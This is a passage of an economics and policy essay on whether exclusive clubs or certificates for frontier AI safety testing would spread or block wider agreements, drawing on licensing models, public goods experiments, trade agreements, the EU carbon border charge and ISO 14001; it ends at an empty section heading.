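Suppose a compulsory set of tests costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with $1 billion in revenue pays 1% of its revenue, while one with $50 million pays 20%. If smaller developers then leave the market and the large company can raise its prices by 2% without losing sales, it takes in an extra $20 million and ends up $10 million better off than without the tests. If it can raise them by only 0.5%, it ends up $5 million worse off.

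A testing fee affects rivals less directly than the costs in Salop and Scheffman's model, which rise with each sale and so push up a rival's prices at once. The fee is the same for ten customers or ten thousand, so a small developer that pays it and stays in business has no new reason to raise its price. The large company gains mainly if a competitor quits or never enters. A fee proportional to revenue would remove some of the disadvantage, but a small firm would still have to find the staff to prepare a model for review.

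A company can sincerely believe in a test that also hurts its competitors, so it is hard to settle the antitrust objections to AI coordination by asking what the companies intend.

*Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Hayne Leland, 1979) models professions whose clients can't judge quality before they pay, the same problem Akerlof described in the used-car market. Leland showed that a minimum standard can help by removing the worst practitioners. But a profession that sets its own minimum may set it too high, because the members who remain also gain from having fewer competitors.

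In an invented example, ten doctors have skill levels from 1 to 10. Each can treat one patient, but must give up other work worth 4. The keenest patient values treatment at 9 plus the doctor's skill, the next at 8 plus the skill, and so on down to the tenth, who values it at the skill alone. Patients can't tell the doctors apart, so they pay for average skill, and the fee is the most that the least keen patient in treatment will pay.

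| Who may practise | Fee | Doctors' combined gain | Combined gain of doctors and patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5.5 | 15 | 60 |
| The best eight | 8.5 | 36 | 64 |
| The best six | 11.5 | 45 | 60 |

Barring the two least skilled doctors does the most good overall. But the doctors as a group earn more if only six practise, and a standard that strict produces no overall benefit.

Leading AI developers would face a similar temptation if they wrote the tests, but the delays would affect them too, which could tempt them to make the tests too weak. Leland's concern applies best to requirements that the leaders already meet and others don't. The independent majority that Hassabis wants on his board would provide some protection.

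His exemption for models below the frontier spares the developer with $50 million in revenue the cost of testing, but it also keeps that developer from getting the label. If buyers who make up 30% of its sales begin to insist on a label, it loses $15 million in revenue, which is more than the $10 million the tests would have cost. Letting exempt firms volunteer for the tests, and certifying those that pass, would solve much of this problem. The certificate would have to be separate from frontier status, and firms that already hold a label might object to sharing it, like Buchanan's swimmers.

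### Starting with the most willing

These objections don't show that negotiators should include every state from the start, because the terms that all participants will accept get weaker as more states take part in drafting. Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth and depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that states can make this trade-off much milder by admitting members in sequence, starting with those most in favour of cooperation.

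The order in which states join can affect how strict a shared rule becomes. Suppose five states want a testing requirement with a strictness of 10, 8, 7, 6 and 5 respectively, where 0 means no requirement, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. If all five start together and any of them can block a further increase, the requirement rises to 5 and stops. If the first two start alone, they reach 8. The other three would each rather have 8 than 0, so they join. All five end up with a requirement of 8, as long as newcomers can't weaken it without the founders' consent.

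The latecomers accept 8 because their only alternative is nothing. At a founding conference they could have held out for something milder, so Gruber's argument partly applies here too. The sequence also has a limit. A sixth state with an ideal of 3 would stay out, since 3 is closer to 0 than to 8. If that state's participation mattered most, a weaker agreement that included it could be worth more.

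Downs and colleagues checked their claims against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. Environmental agreements are a favourable test of those claims, because members generally benefit when another state stops polluting and so have good reason to let it join. Members of Krishna's pact, by contrast, have an interest in keeping other states out.

The argument also depends on the founders being the states or firms that most want strict rules, because the founders set the terms. Hassabis would start with the most capable developers, who are not necessarily the most cautious. Latecomers must also gain something from joining that they can't get outside. If they can free-ride on the added safety, they may prefer to wait.

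### Entry, profit and rivals

These models and the more hopeful ones disagree largely because they differ on whether members can refuse an applicant. In the three-country example, the outsider's firm earns 20.5 while excluded and 27 under free trade, so the outsider would apply at once. The members would lose 1.5 by admitting it, and the pact is a stumbling block only because they can veto the application. Under a rule that admits anyone who accepts the terms, the pact would be a building block. Founders are more likely to agree to such a rule before they know how much they gain from exclusion. A published threshold for AI certification is a rule of this kind, but members regain part of their veto if they can influence later changes to the threshold.

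Members of a club may profit from others' absence in some parts of the club but not in others. Developers lose little by sharing a method for detecting deception in models, and they may gain if a careless rival adopts it and avoids an accident that would damage the whole industry. The club's certificate, however, wins more customers when fewer competitors have it. A club could therefore share its test methods widely and still restrict its certificate.

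In the optimistic models, a rival standard reduces the disadvantage of staying out, so fewer outsiders apply. But it can also make members more likely to support a universal agreement, because they now face barriers abroad. Suppose the outsider in the three-country example responds to the pact by raising its own tariff from 2 to 3, much as a government might require AI developers to meet a separate national standard. A member's firm now earns 26.75, slightly less than the 27 it would earn under free trade, so it supports free trade again. The outsider's firm earns 24.75 and supports it too. If the tariff rises to 4, the member's firm earns 25.5 and still wants free trade. But the outsider's firm faces less competition at home and earns 29.5, so it prefers to keep the barrier. Both firms favour free trade only if the outsider's tariff is between about 2.8 and 3.5.

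## Experiments on small groups, exclusion and public support

Models of clubs assume that firms and governments work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Economists have tested parts of this assumption in the laboratory, where they can set the payoffs and pay people according to their choices. Many of the experiments use a public goods game, a small-scale version of the free-rider problem. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among the players. The group earns most if everybody contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their money, so contributions usually start at a moderate level and fall as the game repeats.

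### Moving to a stricter group

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose whether to play under rules that allowed punishment. The 84 participants played in seven sets of 12. At the start of each of 30 rounds, every participant joined one of two groups and received 20 tokens to contribute or keep. Members of one group then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reward or punish them. Each token spent on punishment cost its target three. The other group had no sanctions.

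| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the group with sanctions | 36.9% | 92.9% |
| Average contribution with sanctions | 13.0 | 19.3 |
| Average contribution without sanctions | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings with sanctions | 39.2 | 51.4 |
| Average earnings without sanctions | 44.3 | 41.9 |

At first the stricter group earned less, partly because its members were paying to punish each other. Participants saw both groups' average results after every round, and almost everyone moved to the stricter group as it began to earn more than the other.

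The figures in the table come from *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023), which repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European cities. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw members of the stricter group did not earn significantly more than the others. More than half of the participants in every city chose sanctions in the first round, so the early reluctance seen in the original experiment did not reappear.

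This is good evidence that people will voluntarily move to stricter rules, provided they can see that those who moved first are doing better. It is less informative about exclusive standards, because anyone could join the stricter group in any round.

The people who stayed out also got nothing from the stricter group's pot, so they couldn't free-ride on it as outsiders can on AI safety. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports an experiment on voluntary coalitions in which few players joined when members had to take full account of each other's benefits. The same requirement keeps coalitions small in Hagen and Schneider's model.

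### Growing from two players to twelve

Sometimes the weakest participant determines how well everyone does. One careless developer might cause an accident that leads to regulation of the whole industry, however careful the others have been. Economists study this problem with a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and earns an amount that depends on that number and the lowest number anyone picks. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) used a version in which each player earned 90 cents if all picked 7 and 30 cents if all picked 1. A player who picked 7 while somebody else picked 1 lost 30 cents.

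No player in this game gains by choosing a lower number than the others. But a player who doubts even one of the others is safer with a low number, and a large group has more people to doubt. When Weber started with 12 players, the lowest choice fell to 1 in all five sessions.

In 12 other sessions he started with two players, who nearly always settled on 7, and added the rest slowly, usually one at a time. In nine of these sessions newcomers saw the lowest choice from every earlier round, and the existing players knew this. Three of the nine groups reached 12 players with the lowest choice still at 7. One group stayed at 5 and another at 3 for most of their time at full size, and the other four fell to 1. In the remaining three sessions newcomers knew nothing about the group's past, and the lowest choice was 1 by the time each group had eight players.

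Slow growth therefore helped only when newcomers knew the group's record, and even then it failed almost half the time. There were also few sessions. If we count each session as one observation, as we should when players influence each other, the advantage over the other groups is only weakly significant.

Downs and colleagues recommended admitting states in sequence because keen founders can set strict terms. Weber's results suggest that a small group can also build up a record that newcomers trust. An AI club would lose this advantage if it kept its members' results confidential. It could publish which developers passed and still keep the test questions secret, as Hassabis wants.

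Weber set the schedule for adding players, who did not choose whether to join. In a separate experiment, he let one participant act as manager and decide when to add players. All four managers grew their groups too quickly at first. Two started again, grew their groups more slowly, and reached 12 players with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, used a public goods game, in which players have a reason to cheat. A small cooperative group took in people from a less cooperative group, either all at once or one at a time. Slow entry led to more cooperation and left both the original members and the newcomers better off. A club that admits a few developers a year might therefore benefit later entrants too, although some would have to wait longer to join.

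### When members want the group to grow

In the experiments in *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision* (Charness and Yang, 2008), participants controlled group membership themselves. Nine people began in three groups of three and played a public goods game with 25 tokens each per round. After every three rounds, anyone could leave their group. Those who remained could expel a member by majority vote, and two groups could merge if at least 60% of each agreed. Expelled members could later join another group or return to the same one.

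In the first version, with 63 participants, each token in the pot was worth more to larger groups, with a value of 1.46 tokens to a group of three and 2.58 to a group of nine. In the second version, with 54 participants, the value reached 1.6 for a group of four and rose no further for larger groups. Another 54 people played in fixed groups.

In the fixed groups, contributions fell to between 20% and 30% of the tokens. In the groups with voting, they averaged 91% in the first version, where larger size brought a gain, and 84% in the second, where it did not, leaving out the rounds after the last vote. Voting therefore kept contributions high in both versions, but a group of five or more formed in 54 of 56 cases in the first and in only 17 of 48 in the second. Larger groups in the second version were also more likely to break up.

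These results fit Buchanan's theory of clubs and suggest that an AI club is more likely to grow if its members share the cost of developing tests than if it mainly offers prestige.

Charness and Yang also found that 39 of the 117 participants in the two versions started as low contributors and later became high ones. A permanent ban would have lost these participants' later contributions. In their published article, *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups* (2014), they count this second chance for low contributors as an important part of the result, along with the gains from size and the threat of exclusion.

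*Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result from a game in which the weakest player has the most effect on the outcome. Participants could leave their groups or merge them, and larger groups were more productive. Small groups set an example that doubters eventually followed, and large, efficient groups formed in most communities.

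Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, found that attempts to set up a body with power to punish free riders were about 45% more likely to fail in larger groups, although individual preferences were similar. They point to the voting rule and to non-participants, who were less willing to change their minds when the group was larger. The finding suggests that a universal founding conference would be harder, which supports starting with a small club. But even the larger groups had only a handful of people, and success among a few frontier developers would tell us little about whether dozens of governments would agree.

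### Exclusion as a penalty

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) tested a more severe form of exclusion. Its 128 participants, all Brown University undergraduates, played in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. Each began every round with 10 experimental dollars, and every dollar put in the pot paid 20 cents to each member. If at least half of the members voted to expel someone, that person spent the remaining rounds in a second group with half the money. Each person who voted for a successful expulsion paid a small fee.

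Without expulsion, contributions started at 67% and fell to 8%. When the same people played again with expulsion, contributions started at 83% and reached about 98% by the twelfth round. These groups expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members. Groups that played with expulsion from the beginning expelled an average of 2.25 members in their first game and 1.25 in their second. A few votes were often enough to make low contributors give more before they received enough votes to be expelled. Expelled players earned far less than the rest, but average earnings, including theirs, were higher with expulsion than without it.

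In this experiment, all players started as group members, and the groups expelled only their lowest or second-lowest contributors. A player could avoid expulsion by contributing more. An AI developer that loses its certificate for hiding test results would be in a similar position. But a developer that never qualified because of its nationality or because its models are too weak could not get in by behaving better. The experiment therefore supports clubs that expel members for misconduct, but it did not test restrictions on who may join.

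Contributions dropped sharply in the final round, when no vote could follow. The same happened in Charness and Yang's groups after their last vote, when the share of players contributing nothing rose from 20% to 46% over the final three rounds. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that the threat of expulsion had given trust little chance to develop. We would expect a similar collapse among Gruber's reluctant members, who comply because leaving would harm them and stop when it no longer would. A permanent certificate for developers would have a similar weakness, so a club would need to keep testing its members.

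### Payoffs that the experiments leave out

Krishna's argument against small clubs depends on members losing money when they admit a competitor. No participant in these experiments had to decide whether to admit a competitor at a loss. In the game that Cinyabuguma and colleagues used, one more member who contributed everything would have earned each of the others an extra 2 experimental dollars per round. In Charness and Yang's first version, adding a fifth full contributor to a group of four would have raised each member's earnings from 40 tokens to 44. In the 2006 experiment on sanctions, another full contributor would not have changed the others' earnings.

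A label that attracts customers could have the opposite effect. An experimenter could test this by giving members a fixed prize to share and letting them vote on applicants who have already shown that they contribute.

Participants also chose only among groups whose rules the experimenters had written, so nobody could write a rival rule and recruit outsiders to it. Lo Iacono and colleagues suggest letting more kinds of institution compete, including central punishment and reputation systems, which would come closer to a contest between standards. The experiments also didn't include the option of a wider agreement, so they don't show whether members of a small group lose interest in one.

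The participants also differed from frontier developers and governments. Most were students who decided for themselves with small sums at stake, whereas developers answer to investors and governments answer to voters.

### Whether voters would support a small club

Survey experiments measure public support more directly, by asking people about agreements with different terms. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports a large survey in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States on how support for a climate agreement depended on its costs, how countries shared them, participation and enforcement. People preferred agreements with broad international participation, and higher costs reduced support in all four countries. Changes in the terms raised support in the United States from 29% to 47%.

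Bechtel, Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout later studied whether people would accept costly policies at home, such as a carbon tax. According to the German research cluster ECONtribute, their representative surveys showed that the public was more willing to bear the cost if other countries contributed too. People may think a policy is more likely to work when other countries join in, and may also think it unfair to pay alone.

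These preferences would work against Levy's prediction that a small agreement leaves the decisive voter satisfied. In Levy's model, that voter judges an agreement by its effect on her own income and choice of goods. A voter who also cares about how many countries take part would not be fully satisfied with a small club, and her government would have a reason to widen it.

The surveys are only indirect evidence for AI, because households pay a carbon tax, while the cost of a testing requirement falls first on a few companies. Voters who don't expect to pay may care less about whether other countries share the cost. All four countries in the 2013 survey are rich democracies that a small club would be likely to invite. Their citizens' preference for broad participation is evidence about pressure on members, but people in an excluded country might answer differently.

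*Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?* (Gampfer, 2016) addresses the related worry that a small climate club might lack legitimacy and so win little support at home, even if it could cut emissions substantially. It considers features that might increase support, including the share of emissions the club covers, benefits reserved for members and sanctions against non-members. If a government uses these benefits and sanctions to win over its own voters, it also makes exclusion more harmful to non-members, which can provoke retaliation in Hagen and Schneider's model.

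## Evidence from trade agreements

Governments have signed hundreds of trade agreements that favour members over outsiders, and records of the signatories and their tariffs go back decades. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these records cover cases where members might lose money by admitting a competitor and where a small agreement could displace a wider one.

A member of the World Trade Organization normally has to charge the same tariff on a product from every other member. Trade lawyers call this ordinary rate the most-favoured-nation (MFN) tariff. The main exception lets groups of countries charge each other a lower, preferential tariff. If a country has an MFN tariff of 15% on shoes but lets its partners' shoes in free, those partners have a 15-percentage-point advantage over everyone else. The advantage shrinks if the country later cuts its MFN tariff. Members of a free-trade area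 each set their own MFN tariffs, while members of a customs union, such as the European Union, set them jointly.

### Whether exclusion spreads agreements

According to the domino theory, exporters who lose business to a trade bloc push their governments to join it. Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010), in *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, tested this on up to 113 countries between 1977 and 2005. For each pair of countries without an agreement, they measured how much one stood to lose from the agreements the other had already signed.

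Baldwin and Jaimovich's index multiplies two shares. Suppose a country sends 40% of its exports to a large neighbour, and the neighbour signs an agreement with a rival that supplies 25% of the neighbour's imports. The index is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10. For a country that sends 4% of its exports to the same neighbour, it is 0.01. They added up these figures for all the neighbour's agreements. They held the shares fixed at estimates for the start of the period, so that new agreements couldn't change the index by redirecting trade.

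They found that a higher index made the pair more likely to sign an agreement the next year, after allowing for distance, the size of the economies and the state of the WTO talks. Several competing explanations seemed to work when tested alone, but their effects weakened or disappeared once the index was included (Jaimovich and Baldwin, 2010, *Contagious FTAs*). The published article, *Are free trade agreements contagious?* (Baldwin and Jaimovich, 2012), reports no support for the popular idea that governments turned to regional deals because the WTO talks were slow. This counts somewhat against Krugman's view that the blocs were mainly a symptom of trouble in the wider talks.

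These results support the case for exclusive clubs better than a survey of intentions would, because a government that signs a trade agreement makes a commitment. But excluded countries often signed separate deals with individual members instead of joining the original agreement, which created a web of overlapping deals. Jaimovich and Baldwin think this spread is more benign than it looks, though they warn that WTO rules could eventually become the exception.

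Their model also supports Gruber's point about reluctant joiners. Two of its three countries sign a trade agreement, and the third loses business. The third country then signs with one of them and recovers part of that business, but its firms still earn less than they did before anyone signed. It would prefer to have no agreements, but it can no longer return to that situation.

The EU is a closer match for outsiders joining a single club. Baldwin and Jaimovich cite André Sapir's yearly estimates of how much trade the EU diverted from its neighbours, which tended to jump just before the EU took in new members. This fits the domino theory, although countries preparing to join may also have been changing their trade in other ways.

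### Whether members open up to outsiders

If the critics are right that preferences weaken members' interest in wider trade, members should be slower to cut MFN tariffs on the products where their partners have an advantage.

The evidence conflicts on whether countries that give trade preferences to some partners go on to lower tariffs for outsiders. *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?* (Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas, 2008) found that Latin American countries did, and *Preferential Trade Agreements and MFN Tariffs* (Kuenzel and Sharma, 2020) found the same in a worldwide sample. Three other studies looked at the Uruguay Round, the worldwide trade negotiation of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO. *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (Limão, 2006) found that the United States held back from lowering tariffs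 for outsiders, and *The Clash of Liberalizations* (Karacaovali and Limão, 2008) reached a similar conclusion about the EU. *Preferences, Rent Destruction and Multilateral Liberalisation* (Ketterer, Bernhofen and Milner, 2012) used much the same method on Canada and found the opposite.

| Study | Sample | What happened to MFN tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Estevadeordal and colleagues | Ten Latin American countries, 1990–2001 | Fell by almost 0.2 points for each point cut from a preferential tariff in a free-trade area; no clear effect in customs unions |
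| Kuenzel and Sharma | Worldwide, 2001–2010 | Fell by 0.42 points for each point by which agreements lowered tariffs |
| Limão | United States, Uruguay Round | Fell less on goods that preferential partners supplied |
| Karacaovali and Limão | EU, Uruguay Round | Fell by 1.5 points less on goods that partners supplied duty-free |
| Ketterer and colleagues | Canada, Uruguay Round | Fell by 2.2 points more on goods in its agreement with the United States |

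The Latin American study followed 100 industries in each country. Estevadeordal and colleagues compared each year's change in an industry's MFN tariff with the previous year's change in its preferential tariff, controlling for anything that affected all of a country's industries in the same year. The average MFN tariff was about 15%. When a country eliminated a tariff of that size for partners that had supplied 23% of the industry's imports, its tariff on other countries tended to fall by about three percentage points the following year.

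Many of these governments were opening their economies in the 1990s anyway, so their preferential and MFN tariffs could have fallen for the same reason. Estevadeordal and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Cuts in preferential tariffs predicted later MFN cuts, but not vice versa. MFN tariffs also fell further where partners supplied more of a country's imports. And a general enthusiasm for free trade should have had the same effect in customs unions, but the effect appeared only in free-trade areas.

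They explain this by the cost of buying from a supplier whose price before tariffs is higher. In a made-up example, an outsider sells a machine for 100 and a partner sells one for 108. Under a 15% tariff on both, the outsider's machine is cheaper, at 115. Once the partner's machine enters duty-free, buyers choose it at 108. They save 7, but the government loses 15 in tariff revenue, so the country is worse off by 8. If the government cuts its MFN tariff to 7%, the outsider's machine costs 107 and buyers switch back. A government in a free-trade area can make this cut alone, but one in a customs union needs the consent of partners whose firms would lose the sale.

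Karacaovali and Limão's EU study instead compared tariff cuts across thousands of products at the end of the Uruguay Round. The EU cut its MFN tariffs by an average of 2.9 percentage points on products it already imported duty-free from preferential partners, and by 4.4 points on other products. After they adjusted for factors such as lobbying by European producers and concessions from other countries, the cuts were about 1.9 and 3.4 points. The EU therefore lowered tariffs for outsiders on both kinds of product, but by much less where the cuts would reduce its partners' advantage.

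Many of those partners were developing countries from which the EU wanted help with migration, drugs or labour standards. A lower MFN tariff would have made their privileged access less valuable and given them less reason to help. Limão formalizes this reasoning in *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block*. Karacaovali and Limão give an example from 2000, when the European Commission argued against cutting its support for sugar prices by about 25% because the cut would cost former colonies and other poor exporters 250 million euros.

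The EU's MFN tariffs showed no such effect when countries joined the EU itself. Karacaovali and Limão suggest that the EU can pay full members directly from its budget, so it doesn't need to protect the value of a trade preference. Their study and the Latin American one disagree about looser agreements, but neither found that customs unions had a clear effect either way.

The EU result is also less secure than the original paper suggests. Partners supplied 94% of the products in the sample duty-free, which leaves a small group for comparison. About half of that group came from the heavily protected food industry, and excluding food reduced the estimated effect but didn't eliminate it. Products without preferences also started with higher tariffs, 12.8% on average against 7.6%, and negotiators may have cut those tariffs more because they were higher. Karacaovali and Limão checked for this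 and said their result held.

Ketterer (2015), in *EU Regionalism and External Tariff Protection*, repeated the test and reached a different conclusion. The effect was 1.9 points in his main version but fell to 0.8 when he included each product's starting tariff. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.6, so it is compatible with both no effect and the original estimate of 1.5. The cause of the drop is unclear, because the two groups of products had almost the same average starting tariff in this version. Given Ketterer's result, the EU evidence suggests but does not prove that clubs block wider agreements.

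The Canadian study makes it unlikely that the method alone explains the conflict. Canada signed its agreement with the United States in 1988 to get access to a much larger market, and had to let strong American competitors into its own. Ketterer and colleagues argue that protected Canadian industries then had less to gain from keeping out other foreign competitors, so they resisted MFN cuts less. Baldwin predicts something similar in his "juggernaut" argument. *Complements or Substitutes*, another study of Latin America, also found differences between industries. Preferential and wider tariff cuts went together in some, had no connection in others and in a few cases worked against each other.

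Members' aims seem to matter more than whether the agreement is exclusive. Governments that used access to an AI club to win other favours would be in the EU's position. A government whose businesses were paying too much for certified models would have a reason to let others in, as the Latin American governments did, if it could do so without asking the other members.

### Open and closed agreements at the WTO

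The WTO also has plurilateral agreements, which only some of its members sign. Two of them treat non-signatories in opposite ways. Countries that sign the Information Technology Agreement remove their tariffs on products such as computers and semiconductors for every WTO member, including those that haven't signed. Under the Government Procurement Agreement, governments let foreign firms compete for public contracts only if the firms' home countries have also signed.

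| | Information Technology Agreement | Government Procurement Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | All WTO members | Signatories only |
| Founding membership | 29 participants in 1996 | 7 parties in 1996, counting the EU as one |
| Current membership | More than 80 participants | 22 parties, covering 49 WTO members |
| Coverage | About 97% of world trade in the original products | Contracts worth about $1.7 trillion a year |

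The open agreement grew more, even though exporters in non-member countries already enjoyed its benefits. Its founders limited free riding by delaying its start until participants accounted for about 90% of world trade in the products it covered. The remaining outsiders were then too small to matter much. This approach could suit frontier AI because a few companies make most of the leading models. However, a single careless outsider can do more damage in AI than in the computer trade.

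Some of the growth in membership had little to do with either design. Countries that joined the EU entered both agreements automatically. Others, including China, accepted the technology agreement as a condition of joining the WTO. Removing tariffs on computers is also easier than opening public contracts, because a country's own businesses want cheap computers while its construction firms want the contracts for themselves. With only two agreements, we can't separate the effect of restricting benefits to members from the effect of public contracts being harder to open.

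The procurement agreement shows how a closed club treats an applicant. The applicant must negotiate with the existing parties over which of its ministries, regions and state companies will open their contracts. China applied in 2007 and improved its offer several times, but still had not satisfied the parties by 2025. China evidently wanted to join, as supporters of exclusivity would predict, but the members had a reason to hold out for better terms, since admitting China would give Chinese firms access to their public contracts.

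Countries may also oppose an agreement that offers them benefits without requiring anything in return. More than 120 WTO members, many of them developing countries, backed the Investment Facilitation for Development agreement, which aims to simplify investment procedures and make them more transparent. The agreement binds only those that sign it, but the WTO can add a plurilateral agreement to its rulebook only by consensus. India, South Africa and Turkey objected at the ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi in February 2024.

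India argued that investment lay outside the WTO's mandate and that members had never agreed by consensus to negotiate on it. It also feared that groups of members would set the agenda by writing agreements among themselves and presenting them to everyone else. That objection was about who writes the rules, so lower costs or better market access would not have met it. Gomez makes much the same complaint about AI standards, and a club would still have to answer it even if it offered its tests to everyone for free.

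### How optional codes became general rules

The strongest precedent for a small agreement becoming nearly universal comes from the end of the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations. The previous round, the Tokyo Round, produced nine optional agreements, or "codes", in 1979, on subjects such as subsidies, customs valuation and product standards. Most developing countries stayed out of most of them. When the WTO opened in 1995, revised versions of five codes became binding on every member. One was the Standards Code, which became the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

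In *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), the legal scholar Richard Steinberg explains how the United States and the European Community got other countries to accept all the results of the Uruguay Round. They had the results put into a single package, which countries had to accept or reject as a whole. They then left the old GATT and joined the new World Trade Organization, which ended their obligation to give most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment to any country that stayed behind under the old treaty. A country that refused the package therefore risked losing guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world.

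A developing country that disliked the new rules on subsidies or intellectual property could no longer keep things as they were, which is the situation Gruber describes. The package offered developing countries some things they wanted, including commitments on textiles and agriculture, and gave them extra time to comply. But most of them had stayed out of the codes for the roughly 15 years the codes were open to them, and they joined when staying out would do them much more harm.

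Supporters of a small AI club can fairly point out that the codes gave negotiators a tested text to work from and did not prevent a wider agreement. But the codes' founders wanted everyone else to be bound, and they could insist on it in a worldwide negotiation. If the codes are any guide, a prestigious label would not be enough for an AI club, which would also need members with the same aim, a similar forum, and a market that outsiders could not do without.

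### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU is testing whether access to its market can spread a rule to other countries. Since January 2026, its carbon border charge has applied to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price linked to what European producers pay. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a foreign government that introduces its own carbon price can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU.

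Unlike Nordhaus's climate club, the scheme has no membership to apply for. An AI market would work the same way if it required safety tests but accepted equivalent results from a developer's home country.

Several countries outside the EU have moved towards carbon pricing since the EU proposed its carbon border charge in 2021. Turkey passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for an emissions trading system, in which companies need permits for the carbon they emit. China extended its national system from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025. India adopted the rules for a carbon market in 2023. Britain, which already had a carbon price, plans its own border charge and agreed with the EU in May 2025 to work towards linking their trading systems.

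Turkey is the clearest evidence that the charge had an effect. The EU buys roughly two-fifths of Turkey's exports, and in 2021 the Turkish government published an action plan for adapting to the EU's climate policies. But Turkey had been preparing for emissions trading since the 2010s, and as a candidate for EU membership it had other reasons to copy European law.

The evidence from China is weaker. The three sectors China added to its carbon market are all on the EU's list, which suggests a connection, but they are also among the country's largest sources of emissions. Chinese officials had named steel, building materials and aluminium as future parts of the system by 2016, five years before the EU proposed its border charge. The charge may have affected the timing. A country can also adopt a carbon market that costs companies little, and free permits reduce what an exporter can deduct at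 the EU border.

A better test would follow Baldwin and Jaimovich's approach and compare countries by how much of their trade the charge affects. If the charge is driving the adoption of carbon pricing, governments whose steel and cement producers depend on European customers should have adopted it sooner, and set higher prices, than similar governments whose producers don't. A list of countries that introduced carbon pricing after 2021 can't establish this, because many of them had already planned to.

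The protests are easier to attribute to the charge because governments name it in them. Russia began a formal WTO dispute over it in May 2025. India has repeatedly called it unfair to developing countries while building its own carbon market, so an outsider can resist a rule and still adopt something like it. China has also objected, and in 2024 it asked the UN climate conference, on behalf of a group of large developing countries, to discuss such trade measures.

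The United States has no national carbon price and did not introduce one in response to the EU's carbon border charge. Instead, the EU promised in an August 2025 joint trade statement to work on giving American companies more flexibility in how the charge applies.

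## Evidence from private certification and industry bodies

Governments write trade agreements and can enforce them, but only industry and its customers would at first back the certificate that Hassabis proposes. Companies have decades of experience with such schemes in chemicals, forestry and nuclear power, and in finance they have faced standards that they could not refuse. In each case we need to separate reach, which is how many firms adopt a standard, from quality, which is whether those firms then behave better, because a standard can spread widely just by being easy to meet.

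### Certificates that customers ask for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published its environmental management standard, ISO 14001, in 1996. A company that follows it adopts an environmental policy, sets targets, puts named people in charge of them and checks its progress. The standard does not limit how much a factory may pollute. Experts from the national bodies wrote it, and large multinational companies helped with the drafting and then promoted the standard. Any organisation may adopt it and pay an independent auditor for a certificate.

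By the end of 2009, more than 220,000 sites in over 150 countries had an ISO 14001 environmental management certificate. In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) followed 108 countries for seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt ISO 14001 if their country's main export markets had already adopted it. So if two countries exported the same amount, we would expect firms to get more certificates in the one that sold mainly to places where the certificate was common.

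Buyers pass the certification requirement on to their suppliers. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get factories certified within the next few years. *Is ISO 14001 a Gateway to More Advanced Voluntary Action?* reports something similar in Japan, where certified sites were 40% more likely to assess their suppliers' environmental performance and 50% more likely to require particular practices of them. Each certified firm therefore adds to the demand for certificates, as each new member did in the ten-firm example.

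Published research probably exaggerates the effect of exports on ISO 14001 adoption. Liston-Heyes and Heyes, in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, pooled the published estimates and found substantial publication bias, meaning that results showing an effect were more likely to be published. An effect remained after they corrected for this bias.

The average firm without a certificate doesn't seem to lose much. *The ISO 14001 Environmental Standard and Exports* (Blyde, 2025) found that certified firms in Ecuador were more likely to become exporters, but they didn't export more or increase their exports faster. A working version, *The Impact of ISO 14001 Environmental Standards on Exports*, found that certification raised the likelihood of becoming an exporter by 0.31 percentage points, or about 4% in relative terms, mostly among large firms. These averages can hide large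 differences, since a parts maker whose main customer is Ford could lose most of its business without a certificate, while a bakery would lose nothing.

The evidence on quality is more mixed. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Legal compliance is a minimal standard, but many firms fail to meet it. Their 2014 paper, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the certificate's effect on pollution depended on how strict a country's own rules were, so certification reduced pollution in some countries but not in others.

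ISO 14001 supports the first half of the argument for prestige, since customers spread the standard without a law requiring them to. But every competitor could get the certificate. A supplier that lost a contract because it wasn't certified knew it needed to get certified, and buyers didn't have to wonder whether it was careless or hadn't been invited. ISO now has a similar management standard for AI, which also certifies procedures rather than products.

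### A chemical industry programme without inspections

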